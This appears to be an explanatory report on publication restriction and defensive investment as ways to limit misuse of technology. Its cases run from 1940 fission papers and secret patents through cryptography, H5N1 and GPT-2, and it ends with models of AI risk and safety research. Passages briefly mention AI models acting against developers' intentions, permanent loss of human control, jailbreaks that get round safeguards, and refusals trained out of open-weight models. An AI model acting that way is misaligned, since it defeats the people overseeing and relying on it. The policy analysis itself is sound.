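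Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. He is right to be cautious. Secrecy helped because the American figure would have exposed a mistake the Germans had made, but a cleaner sample of graphite would have exposed it too. Some historians also think that German officials learned about the impurities and still preferred heavy water because of cost. The committee's control was incomplete as well, since in June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of Turner's process without seeing its connection to fission.

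Stopping all publication on a topic can also reveal that secret work is under way. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) describes a letter that the physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942. Flerov had noticed that American, British and German physics journals no longer mentioned fission, and correctly inferred that those countries' scientists were working on it in secret. That November, Stalin consulted four senior scientists and started a bomb project.

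The letter may not have been decisive. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, told an interviewer only that it may have played some role. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports of large British and American programmes, which began arriving shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. Documents that Russia's intelligence service released in 1992 contain an extraordinary amount of technical detail, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II*. A committee that reviews journal articles can't stop spies, but it could make the silence less conspicuous by letting harmless papers through, and Breit's committee did pass some.

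### Wartime patents

The fission papers are only a handful of cases, and we can't know how the war would have gone if they had been published. Wartime patents allow a more systematic test, because the US Patent Office ordered about 11,200 applications into secrecy between 1940 and 1945, or roughly one in 25 of those filed. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied what happened to the affected inventions and firms.

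A secrecy order stopped the Patent Office from examining the patent and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention, with penalties of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Staff from four government agencies reviewed the applications. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift it. The orders covered 38 per cent of applications in radar and 45 per cent in cryptography. At the end of November 1945 the Patent Office cancelled nearly all of them at once, except for several hundred that mostly concerned nuclear energy.

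To test whether the orders kept technology out of public view, Gross identified 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed during the war. He then tracked their use in the text of other patents and in the books scanned by Google. Before 1945, writers used words from secret patents no more than those from other patents, relative to each word's starting level. In 1945 the use of words from secret patents jumped and stayed higher. Words from patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such jump in books.

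This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, though other wartime security measures probably contributed. It is weaker evidence that they stayed out of enemy hands, because a German engineer who obtained a radar design from a spy, or invented it independently, would not have left a trace in Google's books.

The damage to innovation is easier to see. Gross compared firms' patenting before and after the war according to the share of their wartime applications that officials had made secret. Having all rather than none of its applications in a field made secret lowered a firm's chance of patenting there by 27 percentage points in 1946–50 and by 25 points in 1956–60. Among firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the fall in 1946–50 was 67 points. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks it more likely that they cut research, because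 large firms can switch from patents to trade secrets more easily, yet their patenting fell less.

The mass cancellation also let Gross compare long and short periods of secrecy, since an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940, after allowing for the technology and the year. The difference appeared mainly in inventions filed three or four years later and then faded. Secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on work without suppressing the ideas permanently. Gross found no such difference among the government's research contractors, who could request permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. That fits the case for tiered access, although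 contractors differed from other firms in many ways.

### Cryptography

Until the mid-1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had few civilian rivals. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. A practical method, RSA, followed in 1977. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had already worked out the main ideas between 1970 and 1974. GCHQ kept their papers secret until 1997, but outsiders needed only about four years to reinvent its version of RSA.

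In 1981 a study group that the American Council on Education had convened at the NSA's request recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing. The NSA could ask for changes but not insist on them. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented. In 1978 he had received a secrecy order on one of his own ciphers, but officials withdrew the order within months after protests. Many researchers cooperated with the NSA, but the arrangement seems to have kept little of importance out of print. In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its employee Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. Someone who had a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

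Export controls on encryption had legal force. The US government classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. For years the government generally allowed mass-market exports only with keys of about 40 bits, which have $2^{40}$ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values. In 1995 a French student tried enough of them to break one in eight days on borrowed university computers. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg says the controls failed because algorithms and code were portable and global trade on the internet was growing. The controls also weakened defenders. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many web browsers and servers into using weak "export-grade" keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

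Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the controls after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1996 a federal district court held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a ban imposed before publication). A panel of the appeals court agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government dropped most controls on retail and open-source encryption, and the case ended without a final ruling. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may still regulate it to serve a substantial government interest.

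American law makes it hard, though perhaps not impossible, to stop a private researcher from publishing. The strongest exception is for nuclear weapons. US law treats some information about them as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Governments have more freedom to classify their own research and to attach conditions to grants. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights count as speech. A US export rule issued in January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The government announced the rule's repeal that May, before companies had to comply.

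### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. That December a US advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments.

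The plan was to give the full papers to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them. Nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for keeping the text confidential once hundreds of people had it. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that such a system could not be ready soon and favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the advisory board reconsidered after receiving revised manuscripts and more information about the risks, including Fouchier's clarification that his virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air. The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his manuscript to the journal, and he got one under protest. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

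The advice to redact delayed one paper by about four and a half months and the other by about six. No misuse of them is publicly known, but few people could have used them, so this is weak evidence about whether the delay was necessary or full publication was safe. In January 2012 the researchers announced their own 60-day pause on such experiments, but it lasted about a year, longer than the restriction on the papers. The episode did not produce a settled rule. In 2018 a journal published the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, despite microbiologists' serious concerns, as the Partnership on AI notes in its work on publication norms.

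### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published a paper on it, but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the larger versions' weights rather than a written method, which should in principle be easier because readers cannot memorise the weights or copy them from a paper. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version on 5 November.

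By August OpenAI had heard from more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One was Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, who had planned to release his version but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, released theirs on 22 August. They had adapted the code that the University of Washington team published for Grover, and they estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. By withholding its model, OpenAI therefore delayed public access to a comparable one by about six months, and code published by another laboratory helped end the delay.

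OpenAI reviewed its staged release of GPT-2 in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It had found people discussing misuse online but no strong evidence that anyone had misused the models it had released. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated news articles on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. The small difference between the two largest models was one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector identified the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on without other evidence, such as information about the account that posted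 the text.

None of this shows that the delay prevented any misuse. The lack of observed misuse could mean that the restriction worked, but it is equally consistent with criminals not finding the model useful. OpenAI also would not have noticed a careful propagandist using it. The delay did give researchers time to build detectors and test the smaller models first. When public text generators were at this level, six months was also long enough to learn how persuasive the next larger model would be.

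### Norms after GPT-2

Some researchers praised OpenAI for starting a debate, while others accused it of a futile gesture or a publicity stunt. A few people may value openness so highly that no evidence would persuade them to restrict anything, but Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that most differ over three factual questions: how the risk of misuse compares with the risk of concentrating power, whether restriction slows malicious users, and whether much more dangerous systems will arrive soon enough to justify building procedures now. GPT-2 provided some evidence on the second question. Leahy was persuaded not to release his model, but the Brown release shows that persuasion has to work on every rival. The third question now looks much easier to answer than it did in 2019, because developers have built models that can find serious software flaws.

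The Partnership on AI then consulted researchers and in 2021 issued six recommendations, which cover how to decide what to withhold but don't specify what that should be. It asked individual researchers to report more about their work in their papers and to normalize discussing its consequences. It asked research leaders to review possible harms earlier in a project and to commend people who identify them. It asked conferences and journals to consider such harms in peer review and to set up a separate review process for risky papers.

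The Partnership on AI explained why AI researchers cannot simply copy the computer-security practice of warning a software maker before publicizing a flaw. If the flaw is that people believe a realistic fake video, there is no maker to warn. A researcher could tell the people who build detectors, but would first have to find out who they are without alerting everyone else. The Partnership also listed ways uncoordinated caution can go wrong. For example, a competitor might use one laboratory's delay to launch a similar system without safeguards, or a conference might reject a cautious team's paper because the team would not release its data.

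Conferences adopted the mildest of these ideas. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a broader impact statement, then replaced it with a checklist the following year. The 2025 checklist asks authors about harmful uses and whether they describe safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. ICML, another leading conference, requires an impact statement but supplies a standard sentence for authors who see nothing to highlight. These rules make authors consider misuse at least briefly, but they do little to prevent disclosure because researchers usually post a paper online before or during the conference's review.

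### Safety or commercial secrecy?

Large laboratories now publish much less about their best models than OpenAI did about GPT-2, and their stated reasons are often mixed. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for omitting the model's size, data and training method. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) cites a suggestion by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that the industry may need to end its culture of open publication. It also cites Anthropic's statement that the company rarely publishes capabilities research, to avoid speeding up AI progress.

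Some later restrictions are commercial. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers found it harder to publish results that might help competitors or embarrass the company. When OpenAI hid the detailed reasoning of its o1 model from users in September 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model with open weights and a paper on its training.

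Other decisions look more like restraint for safety. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 after training versions of the larger one to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity, and concluding that they fell short of its threshold for high risk. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is another example, although a company can also make money from a restricted release by charging the customers it selects.

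A restriction meant for safety should cover whatever helps attackers most, give vetted defenders access, and relax when defences are ready or a rival has published the same thing. OpenAI roughly followed this approach with GPT-2. It withheld the weights from the public, shared them with outside research partners, and reviewed the decision every few months. DeepMind's reported embargo depends on a paper's value to competitors, so it could delay a harmless improvement in training and let through a dangerous result with no commercial use. Commercial secrets can still reduce misuse by accident, but companies don't choose them for that purpose and won't keep them once the commercial reason has gone.

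### The conditions under which secrecy held

Sandberg compared bans and controls on many technologies, from margarine to nuclear weapons. He found that they tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority decides, and to fail when small groups can develop it cheaply, incentives are strong and many parties are involved. None was completely effective. In his account, secrecy about nuclear weapons fits this pattern because the general principles got out, while controls on materials and key components, backed by considerable political pressure, worked better.

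Publication restrictions also need someone who can recognise the dangerous part. Breit's committee could do this fairly easily with papers about uranium, but it still had to deal with the Berkeley letter after publication. The table applies the conditions to several of the cases and to two kinds of AI result.

| Result | Who could produce it | Scarce physical input | Could a reviewer identify what to hide? |
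|---|---|---|---|
| Fission data, 1940 | A few well-equipped laboratories | Neutron sources for the measurements; uranium and a moderator for a reactor | Usually |
| Encryption, 1990s | Any good programmer | None | Yes, but hiding it was futile |
| H5N1 methods, 2011 | Specialist virology laboratories | Virus samples and containment facilities | Yes |
| GPT-2 weights, 2019 | Groups with about $50,000 and some skill | None that they could not rent | Yes |
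| Weights of a leading model, 2026 | A small number of companies | Very large numbers of advanced chips | Yes |
| A new training method, 2026 | Many companies and universities | Often little, for a small test | Often not |

AI researchers working on general methods meet almost none of the conditions. There are many of them, they move between employers, and their careers and their companies' revenue depend on results. Since most of their advances are general, a reviewer cannot tell which ones will matter to a fraudster. AI also has no equivalent of the *Physical Review*, whose editor in 1939 handled nearly all the important physics papers in the United States. Physicists in 1940 also agreed on who the enemy was. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier but felt they were now "essentially on a war basis".

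The weights of the most expensive models are a better candidate for withholding. Few companies can produce them, the necessary chips are scarce, and the file that needs protecting is easy to identify. But they resemble enriched uranium only until the first leak or open release, because running a copied model takes far fewer chips than training it did. The cost of catching up also falls quickly. In 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy trained a model equivalent to the full GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, about one seventy-fifth of what the Brown graduates had estimated five years earlier. A laboratory that withholds weights should therefore expect a delay of months or a few years, and plan how defenders will use that time.

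Such delays would be easier to sustain if researchers received credit for the work they withhold. Wasil and colleagues recommend that laboratories store unpublished findings in private, time-stamped repositories, so that researchers can later prove they were first. Szilard's group made much the same offer to Joliot in 1939, proposing that journals receive papers and hold them. The French declined partly because a dated manuscript would not have brought them the money that a published discovery could.

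## How can investing in defences and safer technologies reduce misuse?

A delay in publication helps only if defenders use the time. Differential investment pays for protective work whether or not anyone withholds anything.

### From Bostrom's principle to risk-sensitive innovation

Nick Bostrom applied his principle of differential technological development to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a 2019 version of the principle, quoted in the summary *Differential technological development*, he pays particular attention to technologies that raise or lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

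The emphasis on timing comes partly from Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. If so, a ban can only delay a dangerous technology, but people can still influence which technologies arrive before it. For example, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the pandemics that followed Europeans' arrival in the Americas.

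Nobody can test the conjecture within a few decades, but the principle requires only the weaker claim that some dangerous technologies are likely to arrive and that people can change when some protective ones do.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the principle into a proposal for research funders and regulators in a preprint on differential technology development. Bostrom worded the principle in terms of harmful and beneficial technologies, whereas Sandbrink and colleagues ask whether one technology lowers a specific risk that another creates. This is easier to answer, because a funder of voice-clone detectors has to decide only whether detectors would reduce fraud, not whether speech synthesis is good for the world. Their model is clean energy, which governments promoted because it could replace fossil fuels.

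The proposal requires people to anticipate what a technology will do and to change when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Over time, they gave the proposal a more modest role. The October 2022 version calls it a principle of responsible innovation and adds that it can help even late in a harmful technology's spread. The revised abstract describes it as one way to generate options, which people should then judge on wider grounds. The paper appeared in a journal as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), which renames the proposal but keeps its central idea.

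In their announcement of the preprint, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink and colleagues also saw merit in counting methods and institutions as technologies. This broader definition matters for misuse because some of the cheapest defences are procedures, such as calling back to verify a payment request.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandberg divides protective technologies into three types according to how they lower the risk. Voice cloning provides an example of each.

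| Type | How it lowers the risk | Example for voice cloning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies the risky technology | A watermark that the generator adds to all its audio | Covers only the models whose developers add it |
| Defensive technology | Protects people without modifying the risky technology | A detector that a bank runs on incoming calls | Works only where someone installs it |
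| Substitute technology | Provides the same benefit with less risk | A speech generator limited to a library of ready-made voices | Attackers can keep using the original |

Safety technologies depend on the cooperation of the people who control the risky technology. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The US government began requiring these locks in the 1960s, but the military resented them and took many years to implement them properly. It may even have set the codes to all zeros. An AI developer that resents a watermark can likewise put little effort into implementing it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove the watermark.

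The main practical advantage of defensive technology is that others can use it without the developer's cooperation. A bank, for example, can install a detector itself. Sandberg's examples, seat belts and airbags, don't show this clearly because carmakers have to build them in. A crash barrier would be a clearer example, since a road authority can put one up whatever cars people drive.

Safer substitutes are useful only to people who don't need the dangerous feature. The ready-made voices that Kyutai supplied in 2025 are good enough for an audiobook, but a patient who has lost her speech wants her own voice back, which requires voice cloning. Criminals won't switch, so a substitute reduces misuse mainly by weakening the commercial reason to develop and distribute the risky version.

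### What makes a protective technology worth funding

Sandberg is more hopeful about speeding up protective technologies than about banning dangerous ones. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably each brought their technology forward by a decade or more, but he considers them poor precedents because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. He thinks solar power is a better precedent. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total number shipped. Ten doublings at that rate reduce the price by 89 per cent.

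Solar power had an advantage that many defences lack, because people pay for electricity whether or not they care about the climate. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that safety and security are often public goods, which markets undersupply because the supplier captures little of the benefit. He thinks the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Similarly, when a telephone company stops voice fraud, most of the savings go to its customers and their banks.

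Sandberg's conditions for success can help funders choose which defences to support. People must be able to predict what the technology will do, which is easiest when it acts directly on the cause of the harm. Researchers should be able to speed up its development, which favours neglected subjects and those where they can improve an existing technical core instead of inventing new tools. Early work on a neglected subject often produces the largest gains, and Sandberg regards an unglamorous subject as a good sign. Research policy must also be able to affect the technology, because grants do not help if the main obstacle is outside research.

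The finished product then has to spread, so it should be cheap and acceptable to users. It must also compete with alternatives that leave the risk unchanged. For example, a bank might instead buy an impressive detector that recognises only the voice generators of two years ago. Finally, the protective technology must be reasonably safe. Sandberg adds that one funder's support can be enough, so a good project can go ahead even if all the others wrongly reject it.

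Encryption designed to resist quantum computers meets nearly all these conditions. A powerful enough quantum computer would break almost all current encryption, so engineers know the threat precisely and are replacing the vulnerable methods before such a computer exists. Voice-clone detectors meet fewer conditions. Researchers can measure a detector's error rate and build on years of work in audio analysis, but each new generator may reduce its accuracy, and telephone companies have to be willing to run it.

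### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a political version of differential technology development in 2023. He calls it d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin (2025) explains in *d/acc* that it means building technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, without giving more power to central authorities. He applies this to physical security, biology, computer security and information. His examples include indoor air filtering and Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts.

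Buterin defends each part of the name by describing what happens without it. He argues that spreading technology widely while neglecting defence risks either a catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection. Pursuing defence through central control means relying on the central authority's judgement, and he cites the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Trying to slow all technology gives up its benefits and gives an advantage to whoever cheats, though he accepts that restraint can work for a time, as it has with nuclear weapons.

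Sandberg's conditions don't cover who controls a defence, which can matter a great deal for misuse. A telephone company that checks every call for cloned voices must be able to analyse everyone's conversations, and a government could demand that ability for other purposes. A detector on the customer's own handset avoids this problem, but forgers can buy the same handset and test their fakes on it in private, as they could with the Grover detector. Decentralised defence therefore tends to involve more spillover, unless it relies on something forgers can't practise against, such as a secret question agreed within a family.

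Buterin found the criticism from people worried about AI safety most compelling. They argued that building defences might be enough if strong AI were half a century away. But they thought AI could reach human level in three years and far exceed it in another three, so people also had to slow the dangerous work. In his 2025 essay, Buterin accepted this as a possibility and discussed which restrictions he would support.

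He would start with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over and uses to cause catastrophic harm. That would give companies a financial reason to secure their equipment, which partly answers Nielsen's question about how to make safety profitable. If liability were not enough, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. One version would require industrial AI chips to receive weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. So even the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration thinks it might need a restriction to give it time.

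### How much exposure an investment removes

A simple model shows how spillover reduces the value of a defensive investment. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose defences would arrive $G$ months after attackers gain a capability. Investment brings the defences forward by $x$ months, but for each month gained, spillover brings the attack forward by $\sigma$ months. The exposure period is then

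$$E = G - x + \sigma x = G - (1 - \sigma)x.$$

Suppose fraudsters would gain a new capability in January 2028 and banks would have protection in January 2029, so $G = 12$. Extra funding brings the protection forward by six months, to July 2028. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the research also helps the fraudsters, who gain their capability a month and a half sooner, in mid-November 2027. The exposure period falls from 12 months to 7.5. Without spillover, it would have fallen to 6.

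| Spillover per month gained ($\sigma$) | Exposure period with $G = 12$, $x = 6$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months |
| 0.25 | 7.5 months |
| 0.5 | 9 months |
| 1 | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 15 months |

At $\sigma = 1$, the investment moves the exposure period six months earlier without shortening it. Above 1, it lengthens the period, and spending more lengthens it further.

A funder should therefore compare projects by $(1 - \sigma)x$ rather than by how quickly they deliver a defence. A project that gains five months with a spillover of 0.1 removes four and a half months of exposure, while one that gains eight months with a spillover of 0.5 removes only four. Spillover also makes it harder to close the gap completely, which requires $x = G/(1 - \sigma)$. In the fraud example that is 16 months, so the funder would have to start well before the threat appeared.

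In the model, protection arrives everywhere on one day and every month of exposure is equally harmful. In practice, large banks may install a detector long before small ones, and fraud may grow as criminals learn to use the new tool. The model also treats spillover as proportional to progress, although a single paper could give attackers most of what they need.

### Dividing a laboratory's compute

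Funders can speed up protective work without slowing anything else, but a laboratory with a limited number of chips has to divert some from other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and service to customers. In the model, a regulator wants to minimise the chance of catastrophe while limiting both the service that customers lose and the delay to new capabilities.

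The model defines catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control over AI, so its figures do not measure the risk of misuse. It is still relevant because it compares two policies that correspond closely to investment and restraint. Both speed up safety research by giving it more compute. Capabilities arrive on their original dates if that compute comes from customers, but later if it comes from capability research.

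Let $F$ be the level of capability, $\dot F$ the speed at which it rises, and $S$ the stock of safety knowledge. Gan sets the monthly danger at

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

The term $h(F)$ is the danger of spending time at a given level of capability, which arises because people have repeated opportunities to misuse a model and the model has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. The term $k(F)\dot F$ is the danger of moving to a higher level, and its total is the same however slowly the laboratory moves. Safety knowledge reduces both terms in the same proportion. The probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the integral of $\lambda$ over the whole period.

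In the baseline, capability research gets 50 per cent of compute, safety research 5 per cent and customers 45 per cent. At that pace the laboratory goes from automating programming to surpassing top human experts in 18 months. Gan takes the baseline's 75 per cent probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth, and halving the capability share extends the 18 months by only 4.1 months.

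Gan then allows customers to lose 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received during the period. If the laboratory uses the compute it takes from them mostly at the start, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. In both cases $H$ falls by almost half. Using the compute early is better because knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining danger, and because customers value compute more later, when the models are better.

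With this budget, investment alone does nearly as well as investment combined with slowing capability research. The best combined rule Gan tested lowered the probability by less than one percentage point more.

That result depends on how useful a finished model is to customers. Each unit of compute moved to safety research reduces danger by about 25 per cent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because slowing capability research gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new capability arrives. But it also makes customers wait longer for the compute that will become available when the laboratory finishes its capability research. Gan compares the two sources at the point where customers have already given up 11.5 per cent of their service and safety research has about 15 per cent of compute. At that point, it is better to take the next unit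 from customers if they could eventually use more than about 64 per cent of all the compute, and from capability research if they could use less. The threshold is lower when customers have given up less service, because they still have more compute and lose less with each further unit.

The result also depends on how spending on compute is divided at the start. Gan cites one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73 per cent of this spending was not for serving paying customers. When the customer share is this small, capability research becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use everything it released. Real spending shares may therefore justify more restraint than the baseline does.

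The most important input is the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan set its value so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose to treat it as the effect of an initial pause. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, taking compute from customers would reduce the risk more than slowing down, which would mostly prolong the danger at each level.

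The model also assumes a single laboratory with no rivals that respond, a regulator who can see and enforce how the laboratory uses its chips, and safety knowledge that never goes out of date. In the baseline, the danger ends when the laboratory finishes. This fits misuse especially poorly, because criminals will go on using powerful models for as long as they can get them. Gan finds that continuing danger hardly changes where the compute should come from, but it would increase the total risk.

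### Can anyone predict which technologies will protect?

Differential investment requires funders to judge what a technology will do before it exists, and experts have sometimes been badly wrong. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. According to Sandberg, his superiors told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber. Hiram Maxim made the opposite mistake when he said his machine gun would make war impossible.

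Nielsen doubts that people can reliably sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones. Many nuclear powers describe their bombs as defensive. A simple test, such as whether one group can use the technology to kill people in another, fails because it would class vaccines as offensive, since a group could kill people by withholding one. He thinks it is often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, but people who spread misinformation often sincerely believe they are helping.

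Sandberg accepts that prediction often fails but thinks it is easier in certain conditions. One is when a technology's defining feature makes it dangerous. Physicists knew that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than chemical explosives because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually, because people can extrapolate from earlier versions. For example, Sandberg considers it very foreseeable that larger language models will enable new scams. When a technology spreads slowly, people can observe the harm and respond, as carmakers did by adding safety features.

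Ufimtsev's example weakens the case for restriction at least as much as the case for investment. The censors approved publication of a result that helped their country's main rival. A funder who makes a comparable mistake may waste a grant or, if spillover is high, help attackers. Funders can reduce the risk of such mistakes by choosing narrow goals, because testing whether a detector catches cloned voices is much easier than predicting the overall effect of speech research. This advantage largely disappears for research on general methods, where Sandberg expects evaluation to be least reliable.

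### When safety research also improves capabilities

Even if researchers correctly predict one effect of a safety method, it may have others. The best-known dispute over such effects concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano and other researchers concerned with AI safety helped develop the method at OpenAI as a way to make models do what people want.

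RLHF also made language models much more useful. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, whose success drew enormous investment into the field. Critics therefore argue that safety researchers sped up the development of the capabilities they were worried about.

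Christiano replied in 2023 that the effect on the pace of AI was probably small. He argued that companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models useful and would soon have found a way, and that researchers needed a basic method before they could study harder problems. The InstructGPT paper gives him some support, because a version trained only to imitate answers written by people also did better than GPT-3. But his reply addresses what companies would eventually have done, while much of the criticism concerns how soon investors became interested. Nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT's release in 2022, so the size of the effect remains a matter of judgement.

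RLHF's effect on misuse is also mixed. Developers use it to train models to refuse harmful requests, which makes it a safety technology in Sandberg's sense. But a model that follows instructions well is also easier for a propagandist to direct, and GPT-2 had seemed fairly harmless partly because it was hard to steer. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when they asked it to be respectful, but much more toxic when they asked it to be toxic. RLHF reduces misuse only if the refusals prevent more of it than the better instruction-following enables, and users can train the refusals out of an open-weight model.

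The way a field measures progress can also hide spillover. Ren and colleagues examined in *Safetywashing* (2024) whether benchmarks that researchers describe as safety tests measure anything other than general capability. They collected many models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and extracted the single factor that best explained the differences between models. This factor accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation. They then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it.

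Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability. The correlation was around 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A company can raise its score on such a test just by training a larger model, and could then present the result as progress on safety. More capable models also scored markedly higher on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where a higher score is less safe. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, was much more weakly related to capability.

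These correlations matter mainly for how funders spend their money. A prize for the best TruthfulQA score would partly reward general capability, which companies already have strong reasons to pursue. Jailbreak resistance is a better target because ordinary progress does not seem to produce it. The correlations do not show that safety research caused any gain in capability, and a truthful model is still valuable even if truthfulness comes with scale.

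Gan's model gives another reason to measure spillover from safety research early. A laboratory that commits a fixed share to safety research before it knows how well that research works loses little, as long as the research does not also advance capability. If it does, the loss can be quite different from what the regulator expected. Regulators would also find the commitment difficult to check, because a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but not so easily whether the training is for safety or capability.

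Defences outside the model are usually less likely to help attackers. A bank's call-back rule or a better way to report fraud does not improve voice cloning. Research that improves the model itself is more likely to improve it for everyone, including attackers.

### Threats that defences may not stop

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that defensive acceleration is unreliable even if spillover is low. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They think some technologies, above all biological weapons, are much easier to use than to defend against. If AI capabilities eventually reach many groups, including terrorists who are willing to die, threats of retaliation will not deter all of them. Defenders would then quickly need effective countermeasures to every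 weapon of mass destruction.

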